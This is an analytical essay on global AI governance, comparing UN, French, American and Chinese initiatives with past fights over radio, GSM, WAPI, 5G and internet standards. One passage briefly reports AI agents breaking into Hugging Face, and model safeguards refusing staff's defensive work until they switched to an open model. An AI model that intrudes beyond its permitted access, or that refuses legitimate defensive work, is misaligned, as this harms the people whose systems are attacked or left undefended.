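The UN is the obvious place for rules that every country helps to write, and its AI work has continued despite American opposition. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, acting without a vote as it had on the American and Chinese resolutions of 2024. Both deal only with civilian AI. The panel reviews research but can't tell governments what to do, and the dialogue is a forum with no power to make binding rules.

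The consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The first Global Dialogue went ahead in Geneva in July 2026.

China won that vote and the United States lost badly, but the result imposed no new obligations on American companies and gave China no rule it could hold anyone to. UN bodies may still influence how governments think about AI's risks, as the UN's climate panel has done with global warming. Drezner argues that weaker states can block action in universal bodies like the UN, but that this rarely changes the final result because the great powers can move the issue elsewhere. For AI, the United States can use its export programme and bilateral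 deals, and China can use WAICO.

The UN has had more success in producing shared language. At the Security Council in September, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the UN panel, called for AI that remains "under our control", and Pakistan's foreign minister called for keeping "human judgment and control". Roytburg points out that Xi used much the same words at the White House a day later. This could be the start of a norm, or it could be what Drezner calls a sham standard, since nobody at the Council had to say what a company must do to keep a model under control. Secretary-General Guterres wants countries to develop a fuller framework within a year.

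France has sought agreement among a smaller group. On 9 November 2026, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

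The Paris Call resembles the clubs Drezner describes but lacks most of their power. Those clubs worked because the United States and the EU could put pressure on countries outside them, and the governments that signed in Paris can't do that to the United States or China. The companies may matter more than the countries, since OpenAI and Anthropic build the leading models and could follow the same testing practices wherever they sell.

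Several plans for incident alerts now overlap: the American-Chinese channel, the Paris Call, Amodei's global system and OpenAI's proposal for common definitions. They could end up with incompatible thresholds and forms. Agreeing on a form ought to be one of the easier coordination problems in AI, so failing to do so would be a bad sign for the harder ones.

### Countries that join rival schemes

India is probably the best example of a country picking from each side. It co-chaired the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and signed the summit's declaration alongside China, while the United States and Britain refused. A year later it hosted its own summit in New Delhi and joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and critical minerals. It belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation but stayed out of WAICO. India has a border dispute with China and is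 wary of it, but in January 2025 its technology minister announced plans to run DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would let Indians use them without sending their data to China.

Brazil has gone further towards China diplomatically, but its AI bill borrows from EU law. It is a founding member of WAICO, and in July 2025 it hosted the BRICS summit where leaders called for the UN to lead on AI governance. The bill, which Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024, sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. Indonesia joined BRICS in January 2025 while also applying to join the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies.

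Companies also mix American and Chinese technologies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to defend the platform with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. The staff used an open Chinese model instead, as the company's French chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council (Roytburg).

Countries can easily join several schemes while none of them requires much. WAICO doesn't forbid its members to copy the AI Act, and Pax Silica doesn't forbid India to download DeepSeek. The bloc version of the view will be better tested when two schemes impose conflicting obligations and members have to choose. The Emirati firm G42 has already faced such a choice over chips. It had to reduce its ties to China before it received a licence for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It sold its stakes in Chinese companies and promised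 to remove Chinese hardware, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

### Whether buyers can set conditions

Critics of the bloc view can point to G42 and argue that countries outside the United States and China still need technology from one of the two. A government can pass its own AI law, but if that law would deter its only supplier of advanced chips from selling to it, the government has to choose between the law and the chips.

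Supporters of this view reply that suppliers need customers too, so a country with a large market can make demands. In 2018 India's central bank ordered payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India. In July 2021 it stopped Mastercard from signing up new Indian customers because the company had not complied. It lifted the ban eleven months later, once it was satisfied that Mastercard was complying. India got its way without a global payment network of its own, though its domestic card network, RuPay, must have helped.

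Indonesia's experience is less encouraging. In October 2024 it blocked sales of the iPhone 16 because Apple had not met its local content requirement, and it lifted the block the next year after Apple promised new investment. But in July 2025, under threat of American tariffs, Indonesia agreed to exempt American companies from its local content rules.

Buyers therefore probably have more bargaining power over AI models than over chips. A ministry that dislikes OpenAI's terms can use a Chinese open-weight model that is a few months behind. China's alternative to Nvidia is much weaker. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them, according to AsiaOne. He has an interest in saying so, but Huawei's small output supports his view. The Commerce Department's November restrictions also apply to data centres outside the US and China, so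 an operator in Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips may have to turn away Chinese customers even if local law allows it to serve them.

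## What the history of telecommunications standards shows

AI is too new to settle the argument between the four views, but governments and companies have fought over telecommunications standards for more than a century. The cases below differ in who led in the technology, who set the standard and how early, what means they used, and how long the result lasted.

### Radio and the Berlin convention

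In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, sailed home from the United States on a ship with German radio equipment. Near the Isle of Wight, operators at a station belonging to Marconi, the British company that led the radio business, answered the ship but refused to take a message when they discovered that it carried a rival's equipment. Waterbury (1903), one of the American delegates, writes in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* that the emperor responded by calling an international conference.

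Marconi's company refused rivals' messages as a matter of policy. It ran coastal stations on both sides of the Atlantic, so a shipowner who wanted to reach them had to carry Marconi equipment. Katz and Shapiro's theory predicts this behaviour, since the firm with the largest network has the most to lose from compatibility.

Marconi's technical lead was less certain than its commercial lead. When the US Navy compared several makes of equipment, a German system did best, and Waterbury adds that Marconi declined to compete. Marconi had sent signals across the Atlantic, and its supporters thought it unfair to make the company handle messages from inferior equipment.

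Most of the nine delegations at the first conference, held in Berlin in 1903, opposed Marconi's policy, but Britain and Italy dissented. Italy had the tighter contract with Marconi. According to Balbi, in *Come Marconi influenzò la politica telegrafica italiana*, Marconi let the Italian government use his patents for free, and in return, for 14 years, the government's commercial stations could exchange messages only with Marconi equipment, except in emergencies.

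Twenty-seven countries met in Berlin again in October 1906. Article 3 of the new convention required coastal stations and ships to exchange messages whatever system they used. The American delegation insisted on this rule and, to show that it was practical, reported that the US Navy was already using eight different systems. Germany, which had its own radio industry to promote, strongly supported it.

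The majority could outvote Britain but couldn't make it ratify a treaty, so it offered concessions. A government could exempt some of its coastal stations from serving everyone if it opened others nearby that did. Eighteen countries declared that they would not use this exemption. The Americans also wanted a rule requiring ships to exchange messages with one another, which the chief British delegate promised to "fight … tooth and nail". The conference put that rule in a separate agreement, which 21 countries signed but Britain, Italy and Japan did not. Tower (1906), who led the American delegation, gives it most of the credit in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*.

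Countries that stayed out faced a penalty, because members' coastal stations could refuse messages from their ships. The coalition had a majority of the votes, which alone might not have been enough, but it also had a workable technical alternative and control over many of the ports that Marconi's customers wanted to reach.

### What Britain and the United States did next

Britain decided to ratify the convention in July 1907. In Parliament, Edward Sassoon complained that Britain would have no more say over future changes than Persia or Uruguay. The war secretary, Richard Haldane, replied that Marconi had already agreed to exchange messages with rival systems if Britain joined a convention, a promise the Post Office had required when the company negotiated its licence in 1904 (Hansard, 1907). Sassoon's motion failed.

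Haldane's account is hard to reconcile with Tower's, in which Britain could not fully accept Article 3 without breaking its contracts with Marconi. The accounts may differ because the company had several contracts. Balbi reports that Marconi cited similar clauses in its agreements with the British navy and the insurer Lloyd's. In any case, the licence let the British government make its own leading company comply with a rule it opposed.

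The United States had led the campaign for the convention, but the Senate shelved it in 1908. Marconi's American company opposed it, as did an American rival, the National Electric Signaling Company, which argued that regulation would hold the technology back. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, also blames the Republicans' reluctance to anger big business in an election year.

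American ships then had no right to use foreign stations, which accepted their messages only as a courtesy. The Senate took up the treaty again when the members withdrew America's invitation to their next conference, due in London in June 1912. According to Howeth, the Senate approved the treaty in April, after every other signatory had ratified it. The US government had persuaded other countries to accept its rule, then stayed out of the treaty for more than five years because American companies objected. If Washington leads on AI rules, objections from companies at home could similarly delay its own adoption of them.

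The London conference required all members to allow the exchange of messages between ships. By then the Marconi company had loosened its contract with Italy and settled its commercial fight in Germany, where a new company combined the rival radio businesses and had Marconi on its board (Papers Past's *Wireless Rivalry Ends*). The Marconi company remained a leading supplier of ship radio, so the coalition had ended the company's policy without destroying its business. The regulations signed in 1906 grew into the Radio Regulations that the ITU maintains today.

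### GSM and its American rivals

Europe had several incompatible analogue mobile networks in the early 1980s. In 1982 the Nordic and Dutch operators proposed that CEPT, the body of Europe's post and telephone administrations, set up a group to plan a common system. CEPT created the Groupe Spécial Mobile, which gave GSM its name. The group still had to decide whether the system would be analogue or digital. Also in 1982, European countries decided to reserve radio spectrum for the new system, according to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2013).

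GSM did not look likely to succeed. Haug (2007) recalls in *The Road To GSM* that CEPT's 26 member countries rarely agreed unanimously and often ignored the standards they had adopted. In early 1987 most countries wanted a narrowband radio design, while France and West Germany preferred a wideband one but gave way that spring. Dupuis (2007), in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation*, thinks operators wanted a single standard because it would make equipment cheaper and let customers use their phones abroad.

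Fifteen operators signed a memorandum in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987, promising to build their next networks to the common GSM standard and to open them in 1991. Ericsson's *All agreed* explains that these promises gave manufacturers a market they could plan for and a deadline. An EU directive also required member states to set aside spectrum for GSM. The first commercial network opened in Finland in July 1991.

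The United States let mobile operators choose their own digital system, and four competed: TDMA, CDMA, GSM and Motorola's iDEN. Americans who changed operator often needed a new phone, and each system had fewer customers to spread its costs across. At the end of 2000 there were about 39 mobile subscriptions for every 100 Americans, compared with more than 60 in western Europe. The competing standards explain only part of this gap, because Americans usually also had to pay to receive calls, which discouraged people from getting a phone.

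GSM had about a million customers in 1993 and a billion in early 2004, when it served roughly 70% of the world's mobile users. It spread beyond Europe mainly because a large guaranteed market had already made it cheap and reliable. Each new country made roaming more useful and phones cheaper, which attracted more countries. China accepted GSM as its first national digital standard in 1994–95, according to 3GPP's *Evolution & Globalisation of GSM & UMTS* (2007).

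Patents could have stopped this, but the large suppliers licensed theirs to one another, while the technology reached companies outside Europe one market at a time. Temple (2007) writes in *GSM MoU The Commercial Strategy* that the operators also tried to put all suppliers on equal terms but did not entirely succeed. A company outside the licensing deals could therefore read the standard but had to pay more to make products that followed it.

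Operators in Asia bought GSM because European operators had agreed in advance to buy the same thing. They were not trying to keep access to European customers, so this was not an early Brussels effect. Bach (2000) argues in *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks* that the single standard also enabled European manufacturers to become world leaders. If so, their technological lead came partly from the standard, which is roughly the reverse of what the White House expects for AI.

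The one large benefit of the American approach was that it gave CDMA a commercial trial in the United States, which Europe's single standard would have prevented. Qualcomm, a Californian company, developed CDMA, which lets many phones share the same frequencies by giving each signal its own code. It was a better technology, and the main 3G systems all used versions of it, but that did not put the United States in charge of the 3G standard. Europe and Japan developed their own version, WCDMA, to work with GSM's core network. Qualcomm earned royalties from WCDMA, while GSM operators kept much of their equipment and many of their customers.

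### WAPI

In May 2003 China issued its own security standard for wireless networks, WAPI, to replace the security methods in Wi-Fi, the IEEE wireless standard that American companies had done much to develop. From December, wireless devices sold in China would have to use WAPI. The encryption method was secret, so a foreign manufacturer had to work with one of the 11 Chinese companies that had access to it, according to Ellinger (2006).

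Foreign companies feared they would have to reveal their designs to competitors. Intel said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China rather than comply. China first delayed the requirement until June 2004 (Rollins 2004, *WAPI*). In March 2004 three US cabinet members wrote to Beijing to object, and China agreed at trade talks in April to suspend it indefinitely.

China then took WAPI to ISO, where it competed with 802.11i, a newer security standard from the IEEE. In March 2006 only eight of 25 members supported WAPI, according to China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected*. It needed two thirds, and the members approved 802.11i instead. WAPI's Chinese backers accused their rivals of "dirty tricks", and InformationWeek reported that some national bodies complained of intense lobbying during the five-month ballot.

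Lobbying may have lost WAPI some votes, but its more basic problem was that it offered users outside China almost nothing. Wi-Fi equipment was already on sale worldwide, and 802.11i improved its security without making users depend on a Chinese partner. Supporting both standards would have added to manufacturers' costs.

WAPI did survive in China. From 2009, Chinese regulators allowed phones to have Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and Apple added WAPI to iPhones sold there. China's market was large enough to get the standard into phones sold in the country, but that gave people elsewhere no reason to use it. Bradford's theory can explain this, because manufacturers could cheaply make a separate version for China.

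### TD-SCDMA

China did better at the ITU with TD-SCDMA, a 3G standard that the state-owned company Datang developed with Siemens. Most 3G systems sent and received on separate bands of spectrum, while TD-SCDMA alternated between sending and receiving on a single band. In May 2000 the ITU included it in its family of 3G standards, which *Third-Generation (3G) Mobile* (ITU, 2003) describes.

The ITU had approved TD-SCDMA as one of several 3G standards, so no one was obliged to buy it. By the time China issued 3G licences in January 2009, operators in Japan had been running rival 3G networks for more than seven years. Phone makers offered many models for those networks but few for TD-SCDMA. The Chinese government assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the world's largest operator, and let its two smaller competitors use the foreign standards.

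China Mobile, which used China's national 3G standard, had about 190 million 3G customers by the end of 2013, only a quarter of its total. China Unicom, which used the European and Japanese standard, had moved more than 40% of its customers to 3G. Even in China, people who could choose an operator seem to have been slower to take up the national standard, although differences in price and in the phones on offer also mattered.

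Chinese officials knew they needed foreign buyers. In 2008 a Chinese engineer submitted a paper to the ITU inviting developing countries to comment on TD-SCDMA trials in China and abroad (ITU, 2008). Zhao Houlin, then the ITU's deputy head, warned that success at home would not be enough (International Business Times, *China 3G standard needs overseas markets to succeed*). But a foreign operator would have had to pay for a new network with fewer phones and fewer roaming partners, and hardly any did. In 2014 China Mobile stopped expanding its TD-SCDMA network and concentrated on 4G, according to RCR Wireless News' *RIP*.

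China's 4G technology, TD-LTE, had much more success abroad. It also used a single band, but the companies in 3GPP had made it part of the LTE standard that everyone else was adopting. One chip could support both versions of LTE at little extra cost. Operators in India, Japan and the United States used TD-LTE, including some that had no wish to help China. Chinese engineers had more influence once they contributed to the world standard instead of offering a rival to it.

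### 5G and the Huawei bans

In November 2016, 3GPP delegates met in Reno, Nevada, to choose error-correcting codes for 5G. These codes add extra bits to a message so the receiver can repair errors caused by a weak signal. Qualcomm and many other companies backed LDPC codes, which Robert Gallager had invented at MIT around 1960. Huawei backed polar codes, invented by Erdal Arıkan, a professor in Turkey, and published in 2009.

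The delegates chose LDPC for the channels that carry users' data and polar codes for most of the control channels, which tell a phone when and how to transmit. Huawei won the smaller part, but every 5G phone now uses polar codes. The choice was largely technical, since LDPC suits long blocks of data at high speed and polar codes work well for short messages. Nationalism became an issue later, in 2018, when Chinese internet users attacked the computer maker Lenovo for having supported LDPC in an earlier round, and its founder had to defend the company's patriotism.

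People who think China dominated 5G standards usually cite patents. A company declares a patent to a standards body when it believes that nobody can follow a standard without using the patent. In a 2019 count by the data company IPlytics, Chinese companies owned about 34% of declared 5G patents and American companies about 14%. Chinese companies had played little part in writing GSM, so this is good evidence that they had become major contributors.

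The share of declared patents doesn't measure control very well, however. Companies decide what to declare, standards bodies don't check whether each patent is essential, and over-declaring can help in licensing negotiations. When David Goodman and Robert Myers examined 3G patents in 2005, they judged only about a fifth of the declared patent families to be essential. A count also gives a minor patent the same weight as a fundamental one. The owner of an essential patent normally promises to license it on fair terms, so the owner can collect royalties but can't easily keep a competitor out.

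Agarwal claims in *The Silent Struggle* that China's influence over 5G standards let Huawei and ZTE dominate the equipment market. Its publisher is an American group that wants Washington to do more on standards. However, Ericsson and Nokia could build to the same 5G standards, and Huawei's low prices, heavy research spending and huge home market are at least as likely to explain its sales.

The bans on Huawei's equipment show that influence over a standard does not guarantee access to a market. Australia barred the company from its 5G networks in August 2018. Britain allowed it a limited role in January 2020, but in May the United States cut off Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in the security of Huawei's equipment, and in July the government ordered operators to remove it from 5G networks by the end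 of 2027. The United States had no large maker of 5G radio networks, but its hold over the chip supply helped it push Huawei, the leading maker, out of a major market.

The bans on Huawei's equipment did not change the 5G standard. A British operator that replaces Huawei's equipment with Ericsson's still uses polar codes and may still owe Huawei royalties. Huawei also remains the world's largest telecoms equipment supplier, with around 30% of the market, because many countries never banned it.

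### The record against the four views

| Case | Technology leader | Who set the standard | How early | Means | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Marconi, though rivals disputed its technical lead | Most of the 27 governments in Berlin | 1906, nine years after Marconi founded his company | Treaty, licences and refusal of service to outsiders | Still in force in a much revised form |
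| GSM | No clear leader | European operators and governments | 1987, four years before the first network | Reserved spectrum and a joint promise to buy | More than 30 years; some networks still run |
| WAPI | US companies | China at home; the IEEE and ISO elsewhere | 2003, about four years after Wi-Fi went on sale | Domestic mandate, then an ISO vote | Suspended in 2004; later used beside Wi-Fi in China |
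| TD-SCDMA | European, Japanese and US companies | China, with ITU recognition | 2000, nine years before its full launch | Official approval and a state-owned operator | About five years before China Mobile moved on |
| 5G coding | Shared, with Huawei strong in networks and Qualcomm in phone chips | Companies in 3GPP | 2016, more than two years before the main launches | Agreement among engineers | Still in use |

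The history of telecommunications standards fits worst with the view that the technology leader sets the rules. Marconi lost to a coalition despite its technological lead, and GSM succeeded without a clear leader. Technology still mattered, since Qualcomm's work shaped 3G and Huawei gained a place in 5G by contributing research that others could use.

Market size helped Europe much more than it helped China, even though China had more mobile users than any other country when it launched TD-SCDMA. European operators had the advantage of agreeing on a standard before anyone had invested in a digital alternative. China introduced WAPI and TD-SCDMA after its rivals already had the products and users that produce lock-in.

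The support of most states was decisive for radio, where governments controlled the coastal stations, but achieved little for TD-SCDMA, where operators had to spend their own money. Agarwal notes that in 2024 the ITU approved three 6G standards from Chinese organisations, but companies in 3GPP will write the main 6G specifications, so those approvals may matter no more than the ITU's approval of TD-SCDMA in 2000.

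The successful standards all had backing from several countries, which supports the view that no single power can set global rules. But five cases are too few to show how often that holds, and all of them involve technologies whose users benefit greatly from compatibility.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

A radio that can't reach other radios is almost useless, and a phone needs a compatible network. Many AI safety rules don't depend on compatibility in this way. If Japan and Canada require different tests for dangerous capabilities, a model can pass both and work normally in each country. Two tests may be expensive for the company, but its Japanese users lose nothing because Canada uses a different one. Such rules therefore won't spread from country to country the way GSM did, and different national rules can last indefinitely.

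Cheating on AI rules is also harder to spot. The crew of Prince Henry's ship knew at once that the Marconi station had refused their message, but outsiders may never learn that a lab skipped a safety test.

Another difference is how quickly the technology changes. European governments and operators took nine years to get from the first GSM meeting to the first network, and the technology they had chosen was still useful when they finished. A detailed test written for today's frontier models could be out of date in a year or two.

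The comparison works better for the parts of AI that have to connect, such as protocols between agents. Governments can sometimes add safety rules to such standards. The London radio conference, which met weeks after the *Titanic* sank, required certain ships to listen for distress calls around the clock and carry backup power (Howeth). Neither requirement was necessary for two radios to communicate, but the governments could add both to their existing treaty on compatibility.

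## What the history of internet governance shows

The internet offers stronger support than radio or mobile phones for the view that a technology leader's early choices last. American researchers designed its basic protocols in the 1970s, and computers everywhere still use them. The organisation that coordinates its domain names is in California. But the US government spent several years promoting a different set of protocols, and it later protected the Californian organisation by giving up formal control of it.

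### TCP/IP against the official standard

In 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published a design for connecting different computer networks, which developed into TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) labels small packets of data with addresses and passes them from network to network. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets back in order and has any missing ones sent again. The US Defense Department paid for much of the work and moved its research network, the ARPANET, to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983.

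By then ISO had been working for several years on an official alternative, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). European governments and telephone companies supported it, as did the US government and computer makers that didn't want IBM's proprietary protocols to become the standard. Under a US procurement rule called GOSIP, federal agencies that bought new network products from August 1990 had to ask for OSI, and even the Defense Department planned to switch.

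GOSIP required agencies to buy OSI products but not to use them, and they could buy TCP/IP as well. Many kept using TCP/IP, and in 1995 the government dropped the requirement.

TCP/IP had working software and users. The University of California, Berkeley, had included it in a 1983 version of the Unix operating system that other universities could get cheaply. The National Science Foundation then chose TCP/IP for a network linking American universities. By October 1990, two months after GOSIP became compulsory, the internet connected about 300,000 computers. The universities were the early run of buyers that tips the market in Arthur's model of lock-in.

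OSI's committees had also made their standard hard to use. To satisfy everyone, they included many alternatives, such as five classes of the protocol that did roughly TCP's job. Two products could follow OSI and still be unable to communicate, and GOSIP existed partly to tell suppliers which options to pick. The internet's engineers usually built and tested a design before standardising it, and they gave the documents away. David Clark of MIT summed up their method in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code".

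Official standards written ahead of use can succeed, however. GSM's designers wrote most of their standard before anyone had a network, but they had committed buyers and no digital rival with users. OSI's intended customers already had something that worked. Parts of OSI did well once they were useful to people on the internet. For example, browsers check a secure website's identity using certificates that follow X.509, a format from the ITU's standards committee that grew out of the same effort.

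American technology therefore won even though American procurement policy worked against it. This is good evidence that a leader's early users can set a lasting de facto standard, but weaker evidence that the leader's government can choose the standard.

### Who controls the domain names

No government had to run TCP/IP, but the internet's names needed a central list. The domain name system turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. The root zone, the file at the top of this system, lists every ending, such as .com or .fr, and the servers that hold its records. Anyone who can edit the file could in principle make a country's websites very hard to reach.

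For years Jon Postel, an engineer at the University of Southern California, managed the internet's names and numbers under US government contracts. In January 1998 he asked the operators of the servers that publish the root zone to copy it from his computer instead of the government contractor's. Eight did, until the Clinton administration made him reverse the change. That September, with the administration's encouragement, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was set up as a non-profit in California.

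Companies, engineers and users take part in ICANN's decisions, while governments mainly advise. Until 2016, however, ICANN proposed changes to the root zone, the master list of top-level domains, the US Commerce Department authorised them, and an American contractor edited the file. No other government had a comparable role. The US had said it would give up its role by September 2000 but kept it for another 16 years.

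Other governments objected at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. China, Brazil and South Africa were among those that wanted governments to oversee the internet together. In June 2005 the US government said it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root zone. Three months later the EU, which had mostly sided with Washington, proposed a new system of international oversight.

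The summit left ICANN and the American role in place. The US government's opponents got the Internet Governance Forum (an annual meeting with no power to make decisions) and a vague promise of "enhanced cooperation" between governments. The result fits Krasner's finding that a powerful state can ignore demands for an agreement when it can go ahead without one, because the United States would still have had the contract if the talks had failed.

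### Why Washington gave up the contract

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance. ICANN and the main internet engineering bodies then called for a faster move to international oversight. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would hand its oversight role to the internet's users, companies and engineers. Brazil's president, whose communications the Americans had monitored, organised a conference on the subject.

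The role's diplomatic burden had come to outweigh its practical value. The department mostly checked that ICANN had followed its own procedures. Using the contract to remove a hostile country's domain would have given other governments a strong reason to build a rival root zone. But as long as the contract lasted, Russia and China could point to it as proof of American control.

Washington set conditions for giving up its oversight role. The most important was that no government or intergovernmental body could replace it. Four US states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired at the end of September 2016. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Fiona Alexander (2026) writes that the transfer "defanged charges" that the US government controlled the internet. She managed the transition as a senior US official, so she knows it well but is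 not a neutral judge of its success.

The United States kept a good deal of control. ICANN is still a Californian company, subject to American courts and sanctions law. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers are American, and the Commerce Department still has an agreement with Verisign, which runs .com, that limits the company's prices. US courts also decided what happened to Iran's domain, .ir, when American victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran asked for it. The courts refused the request, in a case that ended in 2016.

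ICANN has been careful not to look like an arm of American policy. In March 2022 it rejected Ukraine's request to remove Russia's .ru domain, saying it had to stay neutral. A leader that wants others to keep using its institution may have to accept decisions like this, which make the institution less useful against rivals. The chip licences described earlier work the opposite way, since they are useful to Washington because it is willing to refuse them.

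### The split in Dubai

Between the Tunis summit and the ICANN transfer, governments fought over the internet at the ITU. In December 2012 they met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on international telephone and other telecommunications services. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the revised treaty to give governments a larger role in managing the internet. Some telephone companies wanted websites to pay for the traffic they sent, as callers paid for international calls.

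The conference dropped the most ambitious proposals, and the final treaty said it did not cover content. But it included an article on network security and another on spam. American officials thought the spam article could justify inspecting and blocking messages, since identifying spam requires examining messages. A separate, non-binding resolution encouraged the ITU to play a part in internet policy. Supporters of the treaty saw these as modest requests about problems that poorer countries struggled to handle alone.

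Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed and 55 did not, though some of the 55 only wanted to consult their governments first. The signatories were 62% of those delegations, but Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* points out that they were less than half of the ITU's members. China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea signed. The United States, Japan, the EU countries, India and Kenya did not. The division was therefore not simply between rich and poor countries.

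The new treaty took effect in 2015 among the countries that accepted it, while the others kept the 1988 version. Internet traffic moved between the two groups as before. Unlike the radio coalition of 1906, the majority in Dubai had no way to penalise countries that stayed out, because cutting them off would have meant losing most of the largest internet companies and much of the network.

The split did make governments wary of trying again. Some countries that hadn't signed hoped the ITU's 2022 conference would end the discussion, but the conference revived an expert group on the regulations. USCIB, an American business group, says US negotiators at the conference held off larger changes to a resolution on networks that use the Internet Protocol.

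### Huawei's New IP

Chinese companies also tried to change the protocols themselves. In September 2019 Huawei, two state-owned operators and China's industry ministry presented a plan called New IP at the ITU. They argued that today's internet can't guarantee that a packet will arrive on time, which might matter for remote surgery or controlling factory machines. New IP would let networks guarantee on-time delivery and use addresses of different lengths for different kinds of device.

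Critics in Europe and the United States feared that the proposal would also give network operators, and so governments, more control over who could connect. One feature under discussion would have let a network stop traffic from a particular address. Huawei replied that it was doing open technical research for future needs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers write most internet standards, told the ITU in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that existing protocols couldn't be adapted to meet those needs. By the end of the year the proposal had stalled, even though the ITU's secretary-general, Zhao Houlin, was Chinese.

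Even with the ITU's approval, New IP would probably have struggled to find operators willing to pay for it, as TD-SCDMA did. The IETF has had similar trouble replacing the current version of IP with IPv6, which it published in the 1990s because the internet was running out of addresses. IPv6 has attracted none of New IP's political controversy, yet about half of Google's users still connect without it. Networks found ways to share the old addresses, so many could put off the expense of switching. The early choice of IP has lasted partly because IP is now extremely difficult to replace, even for its own engineers.

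Huawei has since pursued some of the same aims through additions to the existing protocol, which it promotes as IPv6+. This is closer to the approach that worked for Chinese companies in 4G and 5G.

### American protocols without American values

China connected to the global internet in 1994 using TCP/IP. In March 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that controlling the internet there would be like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall". He was wrong, mainly because he expected American ideas about speech to spread with the technology. China now has more than 1.1 billion internet users, and its government blocks Google, Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia.

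China's internet filters use the same protocols as the rest of the internet. If someone in China looks up a blocked site, the network can return a false address. If the connection starts anyway, filtering equipment can read the site's name while the two computers are setting it up. The equipment then sends both computers a forged message, in the correct TCP format, instructing them to close the connection. China didn't need New IP to censor the internet, although a new design might have made censorship cheaper.

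Protocols aren't completely neutral. TCP/IP lets anyone with a connection run a website without permission from the network's operator, so a government that wants control has to add controls of its own. In 2014 the IETF decided that engineers should treat mass surveillance as an attack and design protocols to resist it. Later drafts included a way to encrypt the name of the site a user is visiting, and in 2020 China began blocking connections that used it. Building privacy into the protocol made censorship harder but couldn't prevent it.

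American ideas about the free movement of data have also spread much less than the protocols that move it. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's highest court struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because it thought American law gave Europeans too little protection from surveillance. The US government has since backed away from these ideas itself. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for guaranteed data flows in trade talks at the WTO, and since April 2025 it has restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and several other countries. These policy changes gave countries using American protocols no reason to change them.

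A technical standard spreads when it is useful to the people who adopt it. The values attached to it spread only if they are built in so deeply that they are hard to remove, or if governments already want them. American ideas about speech spread further through services than through protocols, because Facebook could apply its own rules to posts in dozens of countries. But a government can block a service while still using the underlying protocol. AI models are more like services in this respect, while the protocols that connect them to other programs may not reflect any view on speech.

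### The ITU's conference in Doha

The ITU's conference in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026 was the most recent test of who governs the internet. The ITU's members hold this conference every four years to choose the organisation's leaders and decide what it will work on. Representatives of 179 of the 194 member states attended.

Member states of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) re-elected its American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, with 164 of the 173 votes cast (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). She had no opponent, so her first election, in 2022, is better evidence of support. She beat a Russian candidate then by 139 votes to 25.

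The contest for her deputy was much closer. Three candidates remained after two rounds of voting, according to ComNews' *Одна голова хорошо, а двух нет* (2026), and Adel Darwish of Bahrain won. Seizo Onoe of Japan will run the standards bureau, Eric Fournier of France the radio bureau and Nele Leosk of Estonia the development bureau. Leosk unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, leaving no African in the top five.

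China has none of those five posts, but it won seats on the 48-member Council, which oversees the ITU between conferences, and the 12-member Radio Regulations Board, which settles disputes over satellites and the airwaves. The United States also won seats on both. Russia failed to regain the seats it had lost in 2022, when it dropped off the Council for the first time in 75 years. ComNews' *Агония в Дохе. Почему Россия проиграла борьбу за выборные должности в МСЭ* (2026), a Russian editor's account from the conference, estimates that a thousand delegates came to Russia's lunch reception, but many of them evidently voted for other countries.

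Alexander reads the results as a victory for an open internet. She thinks the United States has largely prevailed over Russia and China, which prefer government control, and that open battles over the internet are fading. She also credits Europe and the Trump administration with working together despite their other quarrels. Events outside the ITU give her view some support. In December 2025 the UN finished its 20-year review of the World Summit by consensus. Governments reaffirmed that companies, engineers and civil society should share in governing the internet, and they made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, though Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) notes that the review left some issues unresolved.

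Her reading of Doha may be too optimistic, however. She says the new leadership is in the hands of democracies, but Bahrain is a monarchy whose king holds most of the power. The member states also decide policy, so winning the top posts doesn't settle it, as Zhao's failure to deliver New IP suggests. And she published her article on 20 November, a week before the conference ended.

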